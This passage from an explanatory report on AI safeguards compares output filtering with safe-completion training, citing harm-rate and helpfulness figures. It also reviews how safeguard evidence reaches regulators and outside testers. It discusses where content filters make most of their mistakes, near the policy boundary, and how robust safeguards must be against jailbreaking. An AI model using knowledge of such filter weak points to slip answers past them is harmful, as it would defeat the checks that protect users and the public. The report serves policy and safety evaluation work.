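The biology results matter most for filtering. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the controlled pair of models were equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training was about half a point more helpful. In addition, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If a filter misses an unsafe answer from a model like GPT-5, that answer is less likely to help an attacker.

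OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them its safety policy. In the controlled comparison, the reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30%, with the rest ties. The results support the automated grading, though they cover ordinary prompts and not a sustained effort to break the model.

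Safe-completions may make filtering harder. They encourage the model to say as much as the policy allows, so more of its answers may fall near the line between permitted and forbidden, where a filter makes most of its mistakes. Boundary Guidance pushes answers away from that line, but neither paper tests the two methods together. A developer that uses safe-completions behind a filter should at least count how many partial answers the filter blocks, because each block removes helpfulness that the training was meant to add.

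### Showing the evidence to outsiders

Most of this evidence stays inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in varied real-world use. It also says that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The version published in July 2025 lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safety measure, so signatories could choose others. They report their risk assessment and safeguards to the EU's AI Office before release. The safeguards have to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking and suit the way the company releases the model. The latter requirement broadly matches the decision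 table, since the same filter can be adequate for a hosted model and irrelevant for a downloadable one, but the code sets no maximum miss rate.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists pre-release safety evidence, independent verification of safety claims, and legal powers to obtain access to models among the remaining gaps in regulation. Without access to the model, an outside tester can only measure the finished service, and the result combines refusal and filtering in one number.

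FAR.AI's proposal would address part of this by giving government institutes secure access to models without their safeguards. To complete the decision table, testers would also need the filter on its own, a version of the model that complies, and the threshold the developer plans to use. In September 2026, GovAI published a related proposal for embedded assessments, which it says allow deeper examination of risks that depend on a company's internal systems. The risks of relying on a filter are of this kind, because a developer can change the threshold at any time without users or outside testers seeing the change.
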